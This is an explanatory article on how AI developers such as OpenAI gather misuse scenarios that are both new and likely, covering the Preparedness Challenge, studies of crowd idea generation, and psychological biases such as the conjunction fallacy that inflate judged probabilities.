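# Eliciting AI misuse scenarios that are both new and likely

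## What does it mean to ask for misuse scenarios that are both new and likely?

Companies that build AI models try to foresee how people might use them to do harm. They ask staff, outside experts and sometimes the public to describe possible misuses, then test their models for those misuses and build safeguards. The most useful answers describe misuses that the company does not already guard against and that could well happen. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for both qualities in the Preparedness Challenge, a public contest it launched in October 2023.

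On the entry form, OpenAI told entrants to imagine that they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its models for transcribing speech, producing speech, reading images and making images, and to consider "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse of the model". Its one example was an attacker who uses the models to trick workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware that shuts down the power grid. Entrants described their idea in short text boxes and could add a PDF of up to three pages. OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for using its models for each of up to ten top entries, with a deadline of 31 December 2023. It also planned to look for people to hire among the best entrants, which gave them a reason to show technical skill as well as foresight.

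OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It later listed four grading criteria: technical rigor, uniqueness, scale of potential damage, and clarity. Probability was not among them, although it had been in the prompt, and OpenAI now described the aim as finding risks that were unique "but still plausible". The graders may have considered likelihood as part of technical rigor, but that would be a poor substitute, since an attack can be technically sound even if nobody has a motive to carry it out. The winning topics included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, impeding people's access to medical care, and finding targets for blackmail and scams. According to OpenAI, the best entries came with proofs of concept and showed what AI added over doing the same thing without it, which is usually called uplift.

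Roughly 70% of entrants stressed the danger that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive, writing about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. OpenAI already knew of this danger and had listed "individualized persuasion" first among the four risk areas in the post that announced the challenge. The power grid example also counted as persuasion under OpenAI's own classification. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks that OpenAI published while the contest was still open, placed social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under that heading. People who see an example tend to stay close to it, which may account for part of the 70%, but OpenAI ran no comparison group without the example. Because the entrants had all read the same prompt, their agreement is weak evidence that persuasion is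 the most likely danger.

### New, plausible, probable

A scenario describes a chain of events that leads from an actor's use of an AI model to a harm. Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with the help of an AI model. This definition excludes accidents and cases in which a model does damage that no user wanted.

Suppose a developer tests its model for only one misuse, voice-cloning fraud. The table compares that misuse with three others, using probabilities invented for illustration.

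| Scenario | On the developer's list? | Plausible? | Probability within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swindlers clone a voice and ask the person's relatives for money | Yes | Yes | 99% |
| Customers send shops fake photos of damaged goods to claim refunds | No | Yes | 95% |
| A group spreads fake reports of bank failures and sets off a national banking crisis | No | Yes | 0.2% |
| One fake message makes every depositor in a country withdraw all their money in the same minute | No | No | Practically zero |

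A misuse scenario is new if it is not on the list of scenarios that a developer already tests for or guards against. A new scenario can still be likely: the refund fraud is new to this developer and almost certain to happen. It stops being new once the developer adds it to the list, and a rival with a longer list may have had it for years. Whether a scenario counts as new also depends on how specific the list's categories are. Another of the winning topics in OpenAI's contest was running large-scale cyberattacks that disable victims' computers until they pay. Cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's announced risk areas, so the entry was not new at that level, but it could still have contained a step that no existing test covered.

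In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called a risk "net new" if nobody could have brought about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This criterion is easy to confuse with novelty, but it tests for uplift. The refund fraud would probably fail it, since people could already doctor photographs in 2021, but the fraud is still new to the developer in the example, who has never thought of it.

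To call a scenario plausible is to judge that nothing known rules it out and that each step could follow from the last. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar requirement, that it must be possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm. The fake message to every depositor is implausible because no known means of persuasion works on everybody at once. The other three scenarios are plausible, although in the table the refund fraud is almost 500 times as likely as the banking crisis. A panel that judges only plausibility would therefore reject absurd scenarios but would not rank the rest by likelihood.

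A scenario's probability is a number for how likely it is to happen within a stated period, and it requires a precisely defined event. A loosely worded scenario could cover both "At least one shop pays a refund on a fake photo this year," which is close to certain, and "Fake photos cost one country's shops more than a billion dollars this year," which is much less likely.

The banking crisis is a tail scenario, one with low probability and very large harm. The contest's word "probable" fits such scenarios awkwardly. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined catastrophic risk as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. Few events on that scale are probable in the ordinary sense, but they can still deserve attention. A 0.2% chance per year of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $400 million a year. OpenAI gave no figure for "probable",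 so whether an entrant submitted the banking crisis would have depended on whether they took the word to mean "more likely than not" or only "not absurd".

### Why the two demands conflict, and why both can be met

Likely misuses tend to be known already. Most have a motive that long predates AI, such as money, and a method that people have used before. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on abuse of its own products, OpenAI described the scams it had found as variations on one pattern, in which the scammer contacts a stranger, stirs up emotion, and extracts money. The scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. This fits the general expectation that criminals keep using methods that work, although the evidence is biased because a company mostly catches the kinds of abuse it knows how to look for.

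Developers are also more likely to notice frequent misuses. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of noticing each case, independently of the others. The chance that a misuse goes unnoticed all year is then 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, if it happens 100 times, and 0.95^2, or about 90%, if it happens twice. Any misuse still missing from the developer's list after a year of watching is therefore likely to be rare, so a person who looks outside the list is searching mostly among improbable misuses. A contest that rewards the "most unique" idea pushes entrants even further toward improbable ones.

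However, the argument depends on the 5% figure. If nobody is looking for a certain misuse, each case might have only a 0.1% chance of coming to light. With a hundred cases a year, there would then be about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that the developer would notice none of them that year. A new model also makes some misuses possible for the first time, and these have had no chance to show up yet.

OpenAI has described how it overlooked misuses of this sort. In 2020 it began to give outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model. It designed its rules and detection system around the dangers that it and other researchers had foreseen, such as misleading political content, but the misuse it found was often different. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes.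 Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Both were easy to imagine, and medical spam was already familiar to people who used email. OpenAI published no counts by type, so outsiders cannot tell how common each misuse was. Still, the account shows that a company that had studied misuse for years could leave ordinary, recurring abuses out of its plans or give them low priority.

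### Generating, judging and choosing

In that account, OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some misuses and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so prevalent. More ideas would have helped with the first kind, and better estimates with the second. Asking for scenarios that are both new and likely therefore involves at least two tasks, thinking of possible misuses and estimating how prevalent they will be. A third task is choosing which scenarios to act on, because no developer can act on every scenario it collects.

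The aim in generating scenarios is breadth. The list succeeds if it includes the misuse that later happens, and a foolish entry does little harm because someone can remove it. OpenAI set up the Preparedness Challenge mainly to get this breadth, as part of a work stream on "unknown unknowns". In its 2023 framework, OpenAI conceded that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the Preparedness team responsible for watching for new ones.

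Inventive people may not be accurate judges of how likely their scenarios are, and a wrong judgement can misdirect safeguards. OpenAI anticipated early on that GPT-3 could be used for influence operations, but misjudged the form they would take. People had written long misleading texts by hand in earlier operations, so OpenAI expected long texts to be the danger and capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

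Two established practices are relevant to these tasks. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting judgements, usually with stated uncertainty, from people who know a field. Engineers and regulators use it when they have too little data for statistics. Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs act as its adversaries. A red team can find a new scenario and show that a model can perform a step in it, but a successful test does not show how many people would attempt the scenario. The Preparedness Challenge used the adversary's role from red teaming but did not include the stated uncertainty usual in expert elicitation.

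Choosing which scenarios to act on depends on the size of the harm, the cost of a safeguard and who else is already dealing with the problem. European rules separate this decision from the other two tasks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps developers can take to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. A developer that signs the code commits to identify large-scale risks and develop scenarios for them, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The code has only one sentence of guidance on the scenarios, so developers decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. They can also give their estimates in words, such as "unlikely", instead of numbers.

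The risks a developer chooses to track can differ greatly from those a crowd suggests, as later happened with persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, April 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company's revised framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria is a probability; OpenAI considered likelihood later, when it assessed its safeguards. A nearly certain scenario could therefore fail to qualify, for instance because its harm builds up slowly enough for somebody to step in.

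OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, under different criteria and without a new contest or forecast. It is one of four risk categories in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three categories, and describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage.

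Contests and red-team exercises rarely leave a public record of such choices. Tech Policy Press argued in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety*, a commentary on a later OpenAI contest, that the value of red teaming depends on how its results influence decisions. It asked developers to publish which risks they put first and why. OpenAI said the Preparedness Challenge had brought up new types of risk and would improve OpenAI's testing, but did not say in the same account which of the winning scenarios it went on to test for.

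Responsibility for these choices at OpenAI has since shifted. In August 2026 the journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework again. The Financial Times had reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which ran the contest. OpenAI denies disbanding it. According to the company's account, which Constantin added to *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Under that arrangement, someone above the people who know each field best has to weigh biological scenarios against cyberattacks.

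## What do crowds produce when asked for misuse scenarios?

An open call such as OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge collects ideas from many people who work separately and cannot see one another's entries. Innovation researchers call this parallel search, and much of their evidence concerns ideas for new products. Those studies give some idea of what to expect from a call for misuse scenarios, because in both cases an organiser puts one question to many people and hopes for a few excellent answers. The two kinds of idea do differ; for example, customers can say whether they would buy a product.

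### Few duplicates, but many variations on a theme

Open calls may draw many similar entries, and roughly 70% of OpenAI's entrants did write about persuasion. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) measured how often people repeat each other when they search for ideas in parallel. They took 1,368 ideas from five groups of students in courses on innovation or product development. Each group had between 47 and 63 members, who typically proposed five ideas each, such as a service that seats single people together on flights. Paid raters read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were essentially identical. When Kornish and Ulrich counted two ideas as the same only if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had called them identical, between 87% and 96% of ideas were distinct, depending on the group. With a 50% threshold, between 69% and 87% were distinct.

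They used the remaining repetition to estimate how many distinct ideas the students could have produced in all. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by catching and releasing fish and noting how often the same one turns up again. Suppose a crowd could produce T distinct ideas and is equally likely to produce each one. After n ideas, the chance that the next one is new is e^(−n/T), and the expected number of distinct ideas is T × (1 − e^(−n/T)). In one set of product ideas for college students, 271 of 290 were distinct, which gives a T of about 2,100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,300 to 3,300. The next idea still had an 87% chance of being new. Ideas for classroom technology, a narrower subject, were repeated more often, with 271 of 311 distinct, which gives a T of about 1,100.

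A developer could use the same calculation to decide when to stop collecting scenarios. If 95 of the first 100 are distinct, the formula gives a total of 966 distinct scenarios, so most are still missing. If only 70 are distinct, the total is 131, and the crowd has already supplied more than half. The estimate covers only what this sort of crowd would produce in answer to this question, not every possible misuse. It also assumes that all ideas are equally popular. When Kornish and Ulrich dropped that assumption, their totals rose by 4% to 10%, and the error could be larger in a crowd that strongly favours a few ideas.

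The students seldom repeated one another exactly, but their ideas often fell into the same broad categories, such as travel. The 290 student products covered 88 categories, out of an estimated 103 that a crowd of this kind would ever reach. Across the five sets, the students found between 84% and 90% of the estimated categories. A few hundred entries may therefore cover nearly all the themes that a given crowd would think of, while missing most of the individual ideas.

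OpenAI's experience fits this. Hundreds of entries on persuasion can differ in target, method and harm, so an organiser who sets them all aside as duplicates of a known theme would lose any new details.

Kornish and Ulrich also tested whether ideas with many near neighbours scored lower than rarer ones. Fellow students had rated each idea on a ten-point scale, with questions such as how valuable the opportunity was. Ideas with more near neighbours scored significantly higher in five of ten tests and significantly lower in none, though the effect was small, at most about 0.06 points for each additional similar idea. One explanation is that many people propose a product when many people need it. Similarly, a misuse scheme that occurs to many contributors may also occur to many criminals, but we can't confirm that from product ratings. A developer still has reason to reward uniqueness, because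 it wants scenarios that its list lacks, but it should not expect the unique entries to be better in other respects.

### Working alone and working in a group

The usual alternative to an open call is a meeting. Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming in his book *Applied Imagination* (1957), arguing that people in a group stimulate one another. Psychologists tested this by comparing groups with the same number of people working separately for the same time. According to the summary in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), which draws especially on a 1987 paper by Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, people working separately come up with more ideas, and the ideas are about as good on average.

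The literature offers three explanations. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others wait and produce less, which psychologists call production blocking. Some members leave the work to the rest. Others keep ideas to themselves because they fear a bad reaction. That fear might matter more when the subject is misuse, since an employee may not want to describe a cruel and inventive scenario in front of the team. An open call removes the waiting and much of the embarrassment.

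Most of those experiments counted ideas or averaged their quality, but an organisation usually wants the best few. Girotra and colleagues therefore compared the top ideas from two procedures. They had 44 students from a product design course work in groups of four to invent products for sports and for student rooms. In the team procedure, a group worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid procedure, its members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Every student did both. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the resulting 443 ideas, and 88 potential customers said how likely they would be to buy each product.

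The hybrid procedure yielded about three times as many ideas. Their average quality was also higher, by 0.25 points for commercial value and 0.35 for purchase intent on ten-point scales. A difference of that size is equivalent to roughly 30 places in a ranking of 100 ideas. The gap was wider still for the five best ideas of each group.

Quantity alone would explain part of this. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of thirty about 2.0. Greater variation in quality would also make the best idea better, even if the average stayed the same. In their published study, Girotra and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two procedures differed in variation, and the hybrid groups had the better top ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* quoted Girotra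 as saying that the very best idea requires "a pure brainstorming group", but the article seems to describe an earlier version of the study.

They also tested whether building on other people's ideas helps, as advocates of brainstorming claim. Ideas from the team procedure more often resembled the idea before them, but those that built on a previous idea were worse on average. The experiment had no condition in which people worked alone throughout, so it cannot show whether the twenty minutes of discussion were worthwhile.

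Under both procedures, people were poor at recognising their best ideas. After each session, the group had five minutes to agree on its top five. Even in the better case, the group's ranking had a correlation below 0.2 with the outside judges' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individuals' rankings of their own ideas, made before the discussion, were closer to the judges' rankings. This is a reason for developers to have scenarios sorted by people who did not write them. It is weaker evidence about how well people judge the likelihood of a misuse, because the students were judging market appeal.

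### What lay people foresee

Product studies cannot show which harms people think of. In four studies, researchers asked people, mostly non-specialists, about harms from AI or automated decisions.

Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, about 765 algorithms used by US government bodies. Five workers per algorithm read its description, rated how far they agreed that it could harm society, and explained their rating. After removing poor answers, Barnett and Diakopoulos sorted the remaining 2,560 explanations into topics using software and close reading.

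Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of European Union countries to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harms the news environment. They analysed 119 stories: 35 by news consumers, 41 by people who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 by people working in information technology.

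*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States. Each person thought of tasks that present or future AI could do, chose one, and described the harm that would follow from misuse and from the AI performing badly.

In the fourth study, people reacted to scenarios instead of inventing them. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, many based on reported incidents, and showed them to 960 people in the United States. In one scenario, a newspaper writer uses the chatbot to make up a fatal train accident.

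| Study | What people named or recognised most | What they rarely named or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Diakopoulos | Environment (43% of explanations), efficiency (26%), privacy (25%), financial costs (22%) | Algorithms nobody can interpret, who is accountable for errors, large-scale social change |
| Kieslich and colleagues | Worse journalism, fake news, lost jobs | Security (rare), environmental costs of AI (absent) |
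| Mun and colleagues, answers on misuse | Social and psychological harm (35%), economic harm (33%) | Help for criminals (4%), environmental harm (1%) |
| Li and colleagues | Faults visible in the output, such as invented facts | Developers' earlier choices, such as how they collect data |

The percentages depend heavily on the material and instructions people were given. The environment probably leads the first row because so many of the government algorithms dealt with pollution, waste or climate. Efficiency is mostly a benefit, since in 61% of the ratings, people disagreed that the algorithm could do harm. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that environmental harms were absent from the news stories partly because the instructions pointed people towards the media.

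Even so, the omissions are alike in that people seldom mentioned things that happen out of sight, such as the electricity a model consumes or the way its maker gathered the data. They described what they might see or suffer as readers, workers, patients or citizens. Many of the answers may also have come from public debate, which Kieslich and colleagues suggest is why all three of their groups wrote about disinformation and lost jobs. Harms already in the news are unlikely to be new to a developer.

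Crime and hacking came up surprisingly little, given how much developers worry about them. Unlike OpenAI's contest, none of the four studies asked people to plan as an attacker would, so the public may still be able to imagine such misuse. A criminal starts with something to gain and looks for a tool, whereas participants in *Particip-AI* started with a task they thought AI would transform, often in medicine, education or research, and then considered how it could go wrong.

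Many of the answers were not about deliberate misuse. Mun and colleagues counted "People would lose jobs and incomes" among the harms of misuse, although employers who replace staff with software are normally using it as intended. In the news stories, some characters spread lies deliberately, but others were careless or gave in to commercial pressure. An organiser who wants misuse scenarios has to ask participants to include a person with a motive, or spend time separating such scenarios from the rest.

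How often people mention a harm is also a poor guide to how serious they think it is. Mun and colleagues asked participants to rate, on an eight-point scale, the impact of the harms they described. Economic harm from misuse averaged 5.4, while physical harm averaged 6.7, even though only about half as many people mentioned it.

### How the question, the pay and the recruitment shape the answers

In experiments that Steven Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher published in 1993, people invented toys or alien creatures. Those who first saw a few examples tended to copy features from them, an effect psychologists call fixation. OpenAI's power-grid example may have had a similar effect.

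Background information may have the same effect without looking like an example. Before writing their news stories, participants in the European study read about generative AI's limitations in accuracy, attribution and bias. Many of their stories then featured inaccurate and biased news. Since every participant read the briefing, Kieslich and colleagues could not tell how many would have raised those problems unprompted. An organiser could easily find out by sending half the contributors a call with no example and comparing the results.

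The instructions also contributed to the differences between groups, along with what the writers knew. In a trial run, people had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so Kieslich and colleagues told consumers to write about a consumer, content creators about a content creator, and developers about a developer. Consumers wrote more about mental harm, addiction and damaged reputations, while the few stories about security came mainly from developers.

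Pay affects who takes part and how much effort they make. Each writer in the European study received £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. A writer with an average chance of winning could expect only 20 pence from the bonus, which was little reason to work harder. The bonus may have mattered more for showing writers what the researchers wanted, because they announced that they would judge the stories on whether they were creative, specific, believable and plausible.

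The fixed fee had a clearer effect. In a small first release of the survey, a disproportionate number of responses came from low-income countries, where £11 buys more. The researchers then set quotas based on national salaries, but people in Poland and Portugal still wrote nearly two-fifths of the final stories. About 70% of the writers had a university degree and almost 90% were white. Mun and colleagues balanced their sample more carefully, recruiting equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age bands, though only among US residents who use a survey website.

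A fixed fee also rewards speed. Kieslich and colleagues disabled pasting into the text box to discourage people from using a language model, but they still removed 17 of 156 stories that they suspected a model had written. They dropped any story that showed at least two of four warning signs, which included a score from detection software and a writing time under 20 minutes. They discarded another 20 that had nothing to do with news or generative AI. Altogether they lost almost a quarter of the stories they had paid for. Barnett and Diakopoulos lost a third of their responses, mainly explanations that gave no reason for the rating, said only "it depends", or made no sense. They filtered the responses with a program that was 87% accurate, so it will have discarded some good answers and kept some bad ones.

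OpenAI's contest, by contrast, gave credits to a few winners and nothing to everyone else. Credits are worth most to people who already build things with OpenAI's models. Such a prize probably discourages careless entries, but it may also discourage a bank clerk or a social worker who has seen a relevant fraud and has ten minutes to describe it. Girotra and colleagues paid the volunteers in their laboratory experiment nothing, citing earlier findings that outside rewards can limit creativity, and reported that the volunteers seemed highly engaged. But those volunteers were taking a design course and enjoyed the work, and a developer cannot assume that the public would enjoy it too.

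None of these studies randomly assigned people to different rewards, so they show who took part and how much unusable material each arrangement produced, but not how the same people would have answered for a different reward. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer has more to gain from using several channels with different rewards than from perfecting one.

### What a crowd can add

The best argument for asking a crowd is that its members know different things. One of the government algorithms selected factories for inspection. Its designers had presumably thought about risk and public safety. Some of the workers who read about it pointed out that an unnecessary closure would put people out of work, which could harm their mental health and leave them without health insurance. They needed some idea of what happens when an American factory closes to see this, but no technical knowledge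 of the algorithm.

The other studies contain similar cases. Participants in *Particip-AI* worried that people would lose trust in institutions, for instance in doctors, a harm that Mun and colleagues did not find in the expert classification they used for comparison. The European writers described journalists who use an unreliable tool because they fear for their jobs. Kieslich and colleagues write that existing lists of harms from language models and image generators paid little attention to such pressures. A scenario written as a story also includes a character with a reason to act, which a list of risks usually leaves out. This is useful for studying misuse because a developer has to know who would want to attempt the misuse as well as whether the model can help them.

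However, these studies showed only that the crowd's answers were new relative to published classifications. They did not compare the answers with a developer's own list, which may be longer, or track whether the harms occurred. The results support the claim that crowds add new scenarios to a list, but leave open whether those scenarios are likely.

Barnett and Diakopoulos measured how the number of topics grows as workers are added. One worker's explanation touched on 3 topics on average. Two workers together covered 5, three covered 6.5, four covered 7.8 and five covered 8.7. Each additional worker added fewer topics, but the fifth still added almost one. These counts somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they include general attitudes ("positive", "neutral") and benefits such as efficiency. The number of concerns about bias, privacy and harmful results grew more slowly,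 by about 0.3 per new worker, but showed no sign of leveling off by the fifth. Barnett and Diakopoulos note that they may have measured the volume of thought more than its diversity.

Large numbers should help most when the relevant knowledge is rare. Suppose one person in 200 has the experience to think of a certain misuse. A team of ten has about a 5% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.995^10), and a crowd of 300 has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.995^300). The calculation assumes that the call reaches people at random and that those who could think of the misuse do so and write it down. An example that steers participants towards persuasion, or a prize that only programmers want, lowers the chance. If the people who would think of the misuse are payroll clerks and the call circulates only among software developers, tripling the number of entries will hardly help.

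## Why does a detailed scenario seem more likely than it is?

The people who sort a crowd's entries have to judge how likely each one is, and many entries will be stories. A good story has a character with a motive and events that follow from one another. These details help a reader see how a harm could come about, but each is also one more thing that has to come true. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). People often judge the combination to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

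### Adding a cause

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although an invasion with a suspension is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

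Another of their experiments comes closer to misuse, because the added detail was a motive. Students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and they ranked four possible findings by probability. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and for half the students it added "to prevent him from talking to the police". Of the students given this motive, 50% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others. The motive excludes killings out of revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and is not obvious. A well-written misuse scenario usually supplies such a motive.

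No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the two questions. The group that read about Poland may have learned of a cause that the others had overlooked. If so, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the mistake was the other group's low estimate for the suspension alone. But this can't explain the results when people compared the two possibilities directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms that a patient might have by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Nearly all the physicians they questioned afterwards had understood that a patient with the unlikely symptom might have others too.

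Gigerenzer (1991) objected more broadly that most of the supposed errors in this line of research violate no law of probability. One of Gigerenzer's arguments is that many statisticians apply probability only to frequencies, and not to single events. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that the fallacy becomes much rarer when people count cases. They asked students about a health survey of adult men, and 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. They then tried several remedies on new groups of students:

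| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Original, in percentages | 65% |
| Also asks first what percentage of the men are over 55 | 31% |
| Asks how many of 100 men, instead of a percentage | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

These remedies take little effort, but counting suits a health survey better than a rare misuse. Anyone can picture a hundred men, while a panel judging the chance of a national banking crisis would have to picture something like a hundred versions of next year. Training in statistics also helped with the health survey, where 28% of a group of advanced students who had taken statistics courses made the error. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to provoke errors, so these percentages don't measure how often people make them in ordinary work.

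### Naming the parts

A broad possibility can also seem more likely when somebody divides it into specific ones. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)), where s is support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Naming the parts of H, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support.

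Suppose a panel member is judging whether fraud will be the most costly misuse of AI next year. If the member gives fraud a support of 3 and everything else a support of 7, the answer is 30%. Now suppose the question lists voice cloning, fake refund claims and all other fraud separately, and the member gives them supports of 2, 2 and 1. Fraud now has a total support of 5, so the answer rises to 5/12, or about 42%, even though the question covers the same events.

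Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half the physicians divided 100% probability among two diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50%. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% from the first group and 16% from the second. A misuse scenario's score may similarly depend on how many other scenarios the organiser lists beside it.

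In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. A developer that asks each expert about a different scenario could end up with estimates that are all inflated in the same way. This would be harder to notice because fraud and blackmail, for example, can both happen in the same year, so their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%. The developer can use the sum to detect an error only if it asks a question with a single answer, such as which misuse will cause the largest loss.

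Naming a possibility can make it seem more likely even when people can see that it was chosen arbitrarily, so they aren't simply taking the mention as a hint that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler asked people what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the respondent's telephone number. The answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

Karmarkar (2022) summarises later studies as finding that listing an outcome's causes generally raises its judged likelihood. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through detailed scenarios of a country's future gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. There are exceptions, and one matters for eliciting new scenarios. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming untypical examples can lower the judged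 probability of the whole category. Support theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues confirmed this by asking separate groups of students how likely a patient was to survive or die in hospital, which gave 78% for survival and 21% for death. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

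As a remedy, Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors name the alternatives to a diagnosis in as much detail as the diagnosis itself. In their first experiment, doing this lowered the estimated probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. The experiment does not show that the lower estimate was more accurate, because the case had no known correct diagnosis.

### Picturing the event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without any new detail. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and thought this happened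 because people were creating causal connections. Carroll proposed that people judge an event more likely when they can picture it more easily, which is known as the availability heuristic.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found similar results in 1982 with events in people's own lives. People who imagined being arrested for a crime then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

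The effect is better established than the explanation for it. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many experiments in which people listed a few or many examples of something before judging it, and found that the feeling of ease accounted for only part of the difference in judgements. Vividness also does not distort every judgement of risk. Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks* used the phrase "Biased media, but unbiased minds" to sum up its re-examination of a famous claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes.

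These experiments still give a developer a reason to be wary of contributors' estimates of how likely their own scenarios are. OpenAI's contest told entrants to imagine that they were malicious actors. An entrant who spent a weekend doing so would have pictured the attack far more often than anyone else.

### Long chains and alternative routes

The standard way to check a persuasive story is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a scenario has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones have. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.8^7, or about 21%, but the whole story may seem about 80% likely because each step is. Even with a 90% chance for each step, the chance that all seven succeed is only about 48%.

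Each step's probability must be estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded. A swindler who has succeeded at three steps is probably more skilled than most, and so more likely than an average swindler to succeed at the fourth. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. If an analyst splits one 80% step into two, each half needs a probability of about 89% to leave the total unchanged. If a panel gives each half 80% instead, the split alone lowers the scenario's estimated probability by a fifth.

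An analyst can also underestimate the probability of a harm by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route and treating the result as the probability of the harm. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that when people judge by scenarios, an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. False reports of bank failures are one way to start a banking crisis, but a criminal group might have others. If three independent routes each have a 21% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.79^3, or about 51%.

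An attacker can also change methods partway along a route. Suppose each of the seven steps has a fallback that works 80% of the time when the first method fails. Each step then has a 96% chance of success, and the whole chain has a chance of 0.96^7, or about 75%. Real routes are rarely independent. If all three routes need the same rare skill, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of the harm is closer to 21% than to 51%. Analysts can make the same two errors when they break a scenario into measurable parameters, such as the number of attempts a year.

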